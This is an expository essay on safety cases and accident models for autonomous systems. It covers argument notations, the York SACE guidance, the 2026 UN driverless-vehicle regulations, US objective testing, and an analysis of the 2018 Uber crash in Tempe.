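# Safety Arguments and Accident Models for Autonomous Systems

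## Safety cases, accident models and autonomous systems

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, together with the evidence and documents that support it. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, oil platforms, railways, military equipment and, in recent years, self-driving vehicles. An accident model is a general theory of how accidents happen, which analysts use to decide what counts as a cause. Every safety case depends on an accident model, whether or not its writers notice, because arguing that a system will do no harm requires some idea of how harm would happen.

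If a company wants to run driverless taxis in one district of a city, its safety case is the file it hopes will convince a regulator (or its own directors) that the taxis are safe enough for those streets. A claim is a statement in the file that a reader can accept or reject, such as that the taxi gives way to people on marked crossings. Evidence is material that bears on a claim, such as the results of several thousand simulated crossings. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and here it would have to show that the simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones. Context specifies what the words of a claim mean and where the claim holds. For example, "marked crossings" might mean the crossings on the company's own map, in daylight.

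A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in unfavourable surroundings, such as a taxi travelling at 30 miles an hour after its software has lost track of a pedestrian. The hazard exists even if the pedestrian stays on the pavement and nothing happens. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so assessing the taxi's risk means asking how often its software loses track of people and how badly a collision at that speed would injure them. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of recurring designs and arguments in safety engineering, treats the two terms as synonyms for simplicity. The distinction is still useful because a company can lower a risk, for example by making its taxis drive more slowly, without removing the hazard.

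### Where safety cases came from

Governments used to deal with dangerous technology by requiring specific safeguards in law. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required at least two outlets from every seam. Such laws work well against a repeat of a known accident but do much less to prevent new kinds of accident, which become the main worry as machines grow more complex and less like their predecessors.

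In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens proposed a different approach. Wilkinson (2002), who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, reduces it to two principles in *Safety Cases*. Those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, so regulations should set goals and leave the solutions to them. Controls should also be "reasonably practicable", meaning proportionate to the risk, with some regard to cost. In 1974 an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. A European directive followed, and the British major-hazard regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, their management, possible major accidents and the measures against them. Nuclear operators already had a similar duty as a condition of their licences.

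The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988, explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended a safety case for every offshore installation. Regulations introduced in 1992 required operators to show that they managed health and safety adequately and had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, had accepted its safety case.

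Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade, but it is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to safety cases. For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had changed their safety management systems. These are the audited processes by which an organisation finds, controls and monitors risk over a product's life. (In the taxi company, they would settle who reviews a near miss and who can ground the fleet.) Nine companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced the changes. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. The shock of the disaster, new shutdown valves and ordinary business reasons also had effects in the same years, and HSE was evaluating its own regime. The costs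 are clearer. HSE estimated that the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995.

These early cases were mostly long narratives about a plant and its design. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American type of reactor whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. According to Rushby, reactor engineers had no good way to fit a computer into such a narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. By 1998, according to *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998), military systems, rail transport, offshore oil and nuclear power all needed explicit safety cases. Carmakers have to compile one under ISO 26262, the industry's standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems. For autonomous vehicles the main reference is UL 4600, a 2020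 standard built around the safety case. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes safety cases as best practice for such vehicles since then, though Wagner and Carlan both work for a firm that helps developers build them.

An explicit argument can expose problems that a list of required evidence hides. DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives without explaining why meeting them should make software trustworthy. Rushby wrote out the missing reasoning for one short section and found an ambiguous objective. Its title suggested that engineers should be able to trace every detailed software requirement back to a requirement of the whole system, which checks that nothing superfluous has been added. The text under the title suggested tracing in the opposite direction, which checks that nothing has been left out. A developer could therefore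 claim to meet the objective after doing either check.

### How engineers draw an argument

The argument in a written safety case can be hard to find. In *Safety Case Development*, a 1995 paper from the University of York, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid describe having to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the reasoning. They often found a convincing argument, but readers had to work it out for themselves.

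Their remedy was to draw it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at York in the early 1990s, and Tim Kelly, one of the three, worked out the usual method for building arguments in it. Its current definition is in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims appear as rectangles, under the name of goals. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how lower goals support a higher one, and a circle holds a solution, which is a reference to a piece of evidence. Further symbols carry context, assumptions and justifications. An invented fragment for the taxi, written out in words, might run like this:

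- **Goal G1:** The taxi is acceptably safe for pedestrians in the service district.
- **Context C1:** The service district is the set of streets on the company's map, in daylight and without snow.
- **Strategy S1:** Argue separately over each hazard to pedestrians in the hazard log (the company's running list of the hazards it has found).
- **Goal G2:** The taxi detects any pedestrian in its path early enough to stop.
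- **Solution Sn1:** Report on track tests with moving dummies.

Solid arrows run down from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and from G2 to Sn1, each meaning "supported by". A hollow arrow links G1 to its context. A full argument would have a goal beside G2 for every other hazard in the log, and a hollow diamond under a goal would mark a branch not yet developed. Loops are not allowed, because no goal may support itself, even indirectly.

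Kelly's method builds such a diagram from the top down. The engineer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, and defines the strategy's terms. The engineer then writes the lower-level claims and repeats the process for each until evidence can settle them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the method to an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins defines "routine use" by the treatment guidelines and "adequately safe" by the standard of reasonable practicability, then splits the claim over three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

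Bishop and Bloomfield's claims-argument-evidence form (CAE) has fewer parts. In the taxi fragment, G1 and G2 would be claims, the test report would be evidence, and the strategy would become an argument with its assumptions spelled out. Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish three types of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to get a yes or no, such as a calculation that the taxi stops within a certain distance on dry asphalt. A probabilistic argument gives a number, such as an estimated rate of missed pedestrians. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly linked to safety, such as the team's experience or its compliance with a quality standard. A claim supported by two independent arguments can still hold if one of them is flawed.

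The choice between the two notations matters less than their users sometimes suppose. Rushby finds that they differ mainly in their shapes, the direction of their arrows, and their emphasis. CAE puts more weight on justifying each step, while GSN puts more on the structure of the whole argument. He criticizes both for leaving parts of their meaning undefined, such as how a false assumption affects the claim beside it.

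The diagrams draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue when they cannot prove a claim. He distinguished six elements. In the taxi example, the test report would be the data, and the goal it supports would be the claim. The warrant is the reason the data supports the claim, here that a moving dummy is a fair stand-in for a person. The backing is the support for the warrant, perhaps a comparison of how the sensors detect dummies and people. A qualifier, such as "almost always", indicates how strongly the claim holds, and a rebuttal gives an exception, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

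GSN's core symbols cover most of this, but not rebuttals. The working group added a way of drawing counter-arguments only in the 2021 version. Hawkins thinks the remedy lies mostly in practice, and wants engineers to stop after each round of Kelly's method to look for reasons the new claims might be false. Otherwise they drift into assuming that the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's review condemned the safety case of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in 2006, for making this assumption.

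Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on their premises, and he gave up the logician's separation between the form of an argument and its subject matter. Rushby would keep that separation, first checking that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, and then asking whether they are true. His objection is strongest when someone must decide whether a case is good enough. Safety arguments are nearly always inductive, so their premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it, and there is no agreed way to measure how likely it is. Drawing the argument as a diagram does not solve this problem, and the working group itself warns that GSN only records an argument and cannot establish its truth.

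### Where the accident model comes in

Strategy S1 in the taxi fragment goes through the hazards in the log one at a time. If the log lacks a hazard, the diagram has no box for it, and a reviewer who checks every box will not find the gap. The working group's sample diagram also depends on a complete list, since its argument by elimination of all hazards carries the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified".

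Engineers fill the hazard log by hazard analysis, a procedure for finding hazards and their causes before harm occurs, and what they find depends on how they think accidents happen. Suppose a taxi hits a man who steps out between parked cars. An analyst who believes that accidents begin with a broken part will look for a faulty sensor, and if she finds none, she will have no cause to report. A colleague who believes that accidents come from inadequate control of the vehicle's behaviour will also ask why the taxi was going so fast past parked cars. These two views represent two of several families of accident models.

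Gleirscher and Kugele describe a similar case, a mobile robot in a warehouse. It could kill somebody even with all its components working, because it has no function for stopping early when an obstacle moves. They add in a footnote that this depends on whether a missing feature counts as a fault. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer whose work they draw on, reasons back from the accident through the hazard to the unsafe action that led to it. This method reveals the missing function whether or not it is classed as a fault.

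### What makes a system autonomous

An autonomous system chooses and carries out its actions without a human operator watching it, ready to take over. A car that keeps its lane and its distance while the driver watches the road is automated but not autonomous, because a person still supervises it. Even specialists use the term loosely. Wagner and Carlan define an "autonomous driver" as a system that navigates and operates a vehicle without human intervention, but a few lines later they allow its level of automation to be zero, which contradicts their definition.

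For road vehicles, the term "automated driving system" (ADS) avoids this confusion. It means hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, for as long as the system is engaged. Whether a system is an ADS affects its safety argument. The maker of a lane-keeping car can cite the driver as a safeguard, but should then provide evidence that drivers pay attention, while a driverless taxi company has no driver to cite.

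It can, however, limit where and when its taxis drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a system, such as types of road, speeds, weather and traffic. Context C1 in the fragment is a crude ODD. Wagner and Carlan write the ODD into the top claim of their model argument, so that they claim safety only inside it. If snow begins to fall or a sensor fails mid-trip, and the taxi cannot or should not continue, it seeks a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. Stopping at the kerb normally qualifies, but stopping on a level crossing is much more dangerous, so the company also has to argue for the choice of stopping place.

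Developers of autonomous vehicles are now widely expected to produce safety arguments, under standards such as UL 4600 and rules made in 2026. Critics say there is comparatively little theory about how autonomous systems cause accidents. If they are right, many of these arguments rest on lists of hazards that nobody has good reason to think complete. This claim should be tested, starting with the public record of crashes and recalls.

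## What a safety argument for an autonomous system must contain

The claim that a system is acceptably safe in its domain rests on five premises. For the driverless taxi company they would read as follows:

1. The company has defined the operating domain, and the taxi stays inside it.
2. The company has found the hazards and their causes.
3. The safety requirements control those hazards, and the taxi as built meets the requirements.
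4. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures, meets a stated criterion.
5. The company watches the assumptions behind the argument, and they stay true in service.

The claim depends on all five, so a reviewer's doubts about them add up. Suppose she is 95% confident in each. If her doubts are independent, she can be about 77% confident that all five hold (0.95 to the fifth power). If the doubts are connected, the figure could lie anywhere between 75% and 95%. Nobody can measure confidence in a real safety case this exactly, but a conclusion that depends on five fairly convincing chapters can be much less convincing than any one of them.

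### The five premises

Under premise 1, the company has to say which streets, speeds, hours and weather it built the taxi for. It also has to show that the taxi does not simply drive on when conditions fall outside those limits. Snow can start in the middle of a trip, so "staying inside" means noticing the change and reaching a minimal risk condition in time. The evidence would be a specification precise enough to test against, together with trials at its edges. But a word like "daylight" covers both an overcast noon and a low sun shining straight into the cameras. The company can divide its conditions more finely, but ten conditions with three settings each already make 59,049 combinations, far more than engineers can analyse one by one.

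Premise 2 is the claim that the hazard log is complete. The company would support it with a record of its hazard analysis, including the method, the people who took part and a review by somebody outside the team. The method could be System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Such a record can't prove that the log is complete, because nobody can tell from a log whether a hazard is missing.

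Statistics offers a little help in estimating how many hazards have been missed. Suppose two teams search separately, and one finds 40 hazards and the other 30, with 24 on both lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two such samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap, which here gives 50 hazards. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are still missing. But the estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both believe that accidents start with broken parts, they will tend to miss the same hazards, the overlap will be large, and the estimate will be too low.

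For premise 3, the company has to show that its rules for the taxi are good enough and that the taxi follows them. For example, one rule might be to pass parked cars at no more than 15 miles an hour. That might still be too fast when a child runs out, or the software might sometimes exceed it. Engineers can check whether the limit is low enough by calculation and simulation, and whether the taxi obeys it by design reviews and tests. Tests cover only a sample of the situations the taxi will meet. If it stops for a dummy in 300 runs out of 300, its makers can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of such runs. That is a weak result for a vehicle that passes many people every day, and it is no evidence about other kinds of situation. Much of the taxi's perception also relies on software trained on examples, which engineers cannot check line by line against a specification.

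For premise 4, the company must choose a criterion before it sees its results, because otherwise it can always choose one that it passes. The criterion might be a limit on injuries per million miles, a comparison with human drivers, or the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The company then estimates how often each hazard will lead to harm and how severe the harm will be, and compares the result with the criterion. An average can hide a risk that falls mostly on one group. For example, the taxis might injure fewer people overall than human drivers do, but more wheelchair users.

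Even a strong case for premises 1 to 4 describes the taxi only on the day of its launch. The roads, the software and people's habits all change afterwards. Pedestrians may learn that the taxis always give way, for example, and start stepping out in front of them. To support premise 5, the company needs a list of its assumptions, a measurement and an alarm level for each, and somebody with the authority to take the taxis off the road. This monitoring will still miss any assumption that nobody wrote down, and the first sign that an assumption is false may be a crash. The company may also deliberately change the domain in premise 1, for example by extending its service into the night. It then has to search for hazards again and redo the work that depended on the old list of hazards.

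### The York guidance, stage by stage

The University of York, where GSN was developed, also publishes a method for building such arguments. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, a ready-made fragment of argument with blanks for the developer to fill in. The method builds on the developer's existing conventional safety process and adds only what autonomy changes. The first issue came out in 2022, and the July 2026 version mainly revises the last stage.

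Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide this into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. The developer of an autonomous taxi that was not designed for snow must therefore still argue that the taxi is sufficiently safe when caught in snow.

Stage 1 deals with the operating context. The developer writes down which tasks the system does by itself, since it may need people for others. An office delivery robot, for example, might carry parcels alone but rely on a person to load them. The developer then describes the domain in an "operational domain model", which is like a car's ODD but applies to any machine. Hawkins and colleagues give examples of how much detail the model needs. Some sensors cannot detect translucent doors, so the office robot's model should state what the office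 doors are made of. The model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list adults and children separately.

Next the developer lists operating scenarios, which are sequences of events such as a robot and a person approaching the same corner of a corridor from opposite sides. If a scenario inside the domain is missing from the list, it goes unassessed, and the system may have no protection against it. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for a city street. They want developers to keep the number of missing scenarios small through expert review, simulation and comparison with field data. They also want the system to adapt safely when something unplanned happens.

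In Stage 2 the developer looks for hazardous scenarios by breaking each operating scenario into steps and marking the points where the system has to make a decision. At each decision point she considers the real state of the world, the system's estimate of that state, and the options open to the system. For example, a robot with an object in its path could carry on, slow down, go round or stop. If it detects the object but only slows down, it still hits the object, though less hard. If it fails to detect the object and carries on, it hits the object at full speed. Stopping may create an obstruction. In another example, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there, and the car behind could run into it.

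The result is a hazardous scenario with three fixed parts: the operating scenario, the state of the surroundings and the decision. In the roundabout example, the car approaches, a cyclist is already on the roundabout to the car's right, and the car enters. Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's beliefs out of the scenario because a false belief is only one possible cause of a bad decision. In one of their examples, an insulin pump correctly registers a rise in the patient's blood sugar but endangers the patient by leaving the dose unchanged.

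This is an implicit accident model in which harm occurs when a system makes the wrong decision for its situation, whatever the reason. The model works well for cases where nothing is broken, such as the warehouse robot that has no function for stopping early. It seems less suited to dangers that build up outside the machine's individual decisions, such as a company gradually cutting the staff who help its stranded taxis.

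Stage 3 produces a "safe operating concept". This contains the definition of "sufficiently safe", the safety requirements for the whole system and, where necessary, a reduced domain for use in specified conditions. One of the sample requirements is that a car should keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Elementary mechanics gives the distance. If both vehicles travel at speed v, the gap d must be at least

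d = vt + v²/(2b) − v²/(2f)

where t is the car's reaction time, b is the weakest braking it can count on, and f is the strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. At 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 10 + 40 − 25, or 25 metres. If a wet road halves both braking figures, it becomes 10 + 80 − 50, or 40 metres. A developer who had assumed a dry road could write a precise requirement and build a car that met it perfectly, and on a wet day the car could still run into the one ahead. Hawkins and colleagues accordingly want developers to check such assumptions and write them into the safety case.

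In Stage 4 the developer works out what each part of the system must do for the whole to meet its requirements. For example, the required following distance might become a limit on how late the radar can report a braking car. The requirements at each level must preserve the intent of those above. In Stage 5 the developer must justify the design chosen at each level. Any design introduces its own ways of failing, which the developer considers in Stage 6. A backup computer, for instance, might disagree with the main one about whether to brake.

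Stage 7 covers operation outside the domain, including both planned handovers to a human operator and unplanned excursions. The developer has to show that the system detects the domain's boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for minimising risk while outside it. Stage 8 covers verification, in which the developer chooses a testing strategy, justifies the planned tests and carries them out. The developer may have to return to an earlier stage, for example if design work in Stage 5 reveals a hazard missed in Stage 2.

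The patterns also address a weakness in the simple taxi diagram, which did not show when a hazard was missing from the log. Hawkins and colleagues attach a black square, called an assurance claim point, to the list of hazardous scenarios to show that a separate argument must justify trusting the list. That argument claims that the developer analysed all the relevant decisions and interactions and then validated the results. However, validation consists of a review by a qualified person or further analysis such as simulation, so Premise 2 still depends on somebody noticing what is missing.

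SACE gives detailed guidance on premises 1 to 3 but much less on premises 4 and 5. Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input because it involves people's perception of risk, the exchange of old risks for new ones, and ethical and legal questions. They also leave out safety work after deployment, although their top claim covers the system's whole life. A developer who completed all eight stages would still have to argue premises 4 and 5 by other means. SACE's examples are short illustrations, and fuller case studies are still being planned.

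### UL 4600 and the companies' own frameworks

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that UL 4600 gives assessors criteria for deciding whether a safety case is acceptable but contains no process for constructing one. Many of these criteria are lists of topics and pitfalls that the developer has to consider. The standard calls for indicators that show whether the claims in the case continue to hold in service, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. The lists are useful for premise 2 because they pass on other people's experience. However, a developer who treated them as complete would repeat the weakness of the old mining laws, which guarded best against accidents that had already happened.

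The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework gives developers a model argument they can adapt, which UL 4600 does not. Wagner and Carlan pair the argument about risk inside the ODD with a claim that the organisation developing the vehicle is trustworthy. This claim affects how far a reader can believe the five premises about the vehicle. Engineers who fear for their jobs may leave a hazard out of the log, and a reviewer who looks only at the log could not tell.

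Loba and colleagues, from a German university, a lorry maker and an inspection company, object that frameworks of this type do not explain why the argument should have the structure it has. They base their own proposal on ten requirements, drawn from the literature and from their experience of writing and assessing safety arguments, and they tried it in a project on automated lorries running between logistics centres. Several of the requirements separate things that developers tend to mix. They distinguish an argument that the vehicle reduces risk from an argument that the reader should trust the evidence. They also treat features of the vehicle and features of the process that produced it as different kinds of support, and distinguish obeying the law, which is compulsory, from following a standard, which may be voluntary.

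They also want a "soundness argument", which describes what the developers did about uncertainty in the argument itself, such as commissioning independent reviews or looking for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference). By their definition, an argument is sound if experts judge the remaining uncertainty low enough. Logicians use the word more strictly, for an argument whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them. The experts could all be satisfied with an argument that is unsound in this stricter sense, for example because the hazard log is incomplete.

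Developers publish far less than a full safety case. Loba and colleagues find that manufacturers' public safety reports often only imply a line of argument. Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, is more explicit and has published a diagram similar to GSN. To support its main claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, Aurora argues that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. "Proficient" and "fail-safe" mostly concern premise 3, and "continuously improving" belongs with premise 5. But the public version attaches no evidence to these claims, as Loba and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot judge whether Aurora has proved them.

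Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published its approach in 2023. Its top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the architecture of the vehicle's hardware and software, in the way the vehicle drives, and in the operation of the service. This division helps with premise 2, because a search limited to faulty equipment would miss a car that drives badly when all its equipment works, or a service that leaves a passenger somewhere dangerous. Waymo also describes how it reviews the credibility of its case. Like Aurora's diagram, the publication describes a method but does not include the completed case with all its evidence.

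### The rules of 2026

Safety cases for driverless vehicles became part of international regulation on 24 June 2026, when the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, they also apply to cars that drive themselves in some situations, such as on a motorway, but need a person to take over in others.

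UN Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation (GTR) have much the same technical content but different legal force. Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The GTR is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, and each decides whether and how to write it into domestic law.

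Both rely more on the manufacturer's argument than on fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the drafts depended more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes some of the driving requirements, none of which includes a number. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

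The table compares the UN rules with the five premises. It draws on Sidley's and Inside Global Tech's accounts of the drafts and on the June 2026 amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs. For comparison, the last column shows what a fixed pass-or-fail test could establish.

| Premise | What the UN rules ask for | What a fixed test could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain | A description of the domain, covering geographic limits, roads, weather, light and other road users, and a safe fallback | Whether the vehicle responds correctly at a boundary that the test includes |
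| 2. Hazards | A safety case showing that the manufacturer has identified and mitigated hazards, with scenarios for reasonably foreseeable conditions | Nothing about hazards outside the test |
| 3. Requirements | Evidence from simulation, tracks and roads, with the known limits of each simulation tool | Whether the vehicle performs as required in the tested situations |
| 4. Residual risk | Freedom from unreasonable risk, and safety at least equal to a competent and careful human driver's | Whether the vehicle reaches a set level in the tested situations |
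| 5. Assumptions in service | An audited safety management system, monitoring, reports to the authorities, and use of the findings to revise the hazards | Nothing after the day of the test, unless someone repeats it |

The UN rules clearly require hazard identification, but it is less clear whether they require a particular method. Neither Sidley nor Inside Global Tech mentions an accident model or a compulsory method of hazard analysis. The wording on scenarios in GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to describe how the scenarios they select cover "the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the vehicle will encounter. An engineer who thinks only of broken sensors could honestly call a crash unforeseeable if every sensor worked, and an authority checking her scenarios would need a different accident model to see what she had missed.

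The European Union's rule for fully automated vehicles includes criteria for assessing whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. The authority can use these criteria to check premise 2. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a statement of safety principles, which is now in draft. The Act ties the statement to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which concerns premise 4.

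China published a compulsory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules built on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the standard, if the person in a partly automated car does not take over when required, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights and prevent anyone from reactivating the automated system until the powertrain has been restarted. A regulator can check this behaviour directly, so it has less need to weigh an argument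 about it.

The UN has not finished deciding how authorities should judge a safety case. A guidance document will explain the rules and suggest suitable evidence, but it will be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A list of open items dated 2 October 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, still includes testing safety cases and generating evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but cautions against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

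### The American alternative

US federal law requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley explains. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against these standards, so they need to know for certain whether they comply. They need a test with a stated speed, obstacle and result, which they can run before the vehicle goes on sale and the agency can repeat afterwards. A requirement that the vehicle be free from unreasonable risk does not give them this certainty, because two competent reviewers could read the same safety case and disagree.

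NHTSA nevertheless helped develop the UN rules. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the agency asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, the agency has also studied how 81 of its existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles, including those with automated driving systems. As of March 2026, no federal regulation covered automated driving itself, and the states had been making their own rules. California adopted its latest rules on 28 April 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would replace the state rules with a federal framework.

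Objective tests have real advantages over safety cases. They treat every manufacturer alike, and a company cannot talk its way past a vehicle that has hit the dummy. They are also easier to enforce, since the agency has to show only that the vehicle failed and does not have to find the flaw in several hundred pages of reasoning. They may be easier for the public to trust, too. In a survey of 2,130 American adults cited by Consumer Reports (2026), 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would, and another 20% somewhat supported it. (This shows that people like the idea, and leaves open how well such a test would predict crashes.)

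A fixed test covers only the situations its designers thought of. A manufacturer can tune its software to a published test, and a driverless taxi that stops for every standard dummy may still fail to recognise someone pushing a bicycle. This is less of a problem for conventional cars, because a human driver deals with most of what the tests leave out. A test result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested, which the manufacturer may replace a month later.

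Safety cases have an equally serious weakness under self-certification. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an approval authority reviews the case before the vehicle goes on sale, whereas NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, through enforcement and defect investigations. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also objected that comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It did not reject safety cases, but it wants them independently verified and wants manufacturers to meet the enforceable standards as well.

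That combination is more convincing than either approach alone. A fixed test is strong evidence for the part of premise 3 that it covers, and it sets a minimum that the system must meet regardless of any other argument. It cannot replace the search for hazards, because choosing the tests requires a judgement about how accidents happen. A regulator makes such a judgement, for example, by requiring vehicles to pass a test with a pedestrian on a marked crossing but not one with a person crossing between junctions.

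## What an accident model is, tested on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had no mechanical defect, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. People who accept every fact in it can still disagree about what caused the crash, because they hold different accident models.

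An accident model specifies what kinds of things can cause an accident, such as broken parts, people's actions, company decisions or missing information, and how they combine to produce harm. It covers a class of accidents, including ones that have not happened yet.

A hazard analysis applies such a model to one system before anyone is hurt. An accident investigation produces findings about one event afterwards. Investigators also need a model, because without one they could not tell which facts about the evening of the Tempe crash were worth collecting.

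A probabilistic risk model assigns probabilities to events that an analyst has already chosen. Suppose the software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the operator is looking away 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives one unprotected pedestrian in 100,000. The Tempe operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down, and at that rate the result would be about one in 2,900. Both results assume that the two failures are independent, but people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop watching it (automation complacency). The link between reliability and inattention comes from a theory of accidents, and the calculation omits it unless the analyst adds it.

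A table of crash statistics counts past events under headings, and the choice of headings reflects a theory of what causes crashes. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and that most of these deaths could be "directly linked to human error". The Tempe death fits under that heading, even though a machine was driving. A reader who saw only the heading might conclude that a machine should do the driving.

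### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS. It was travelling at about 44 miles an hour in the right-hand lane, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object, then predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions.

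| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
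| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Emergency, brakes held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gently |

Every time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a class lasted long enough, the software treated her as moving along the lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

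When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

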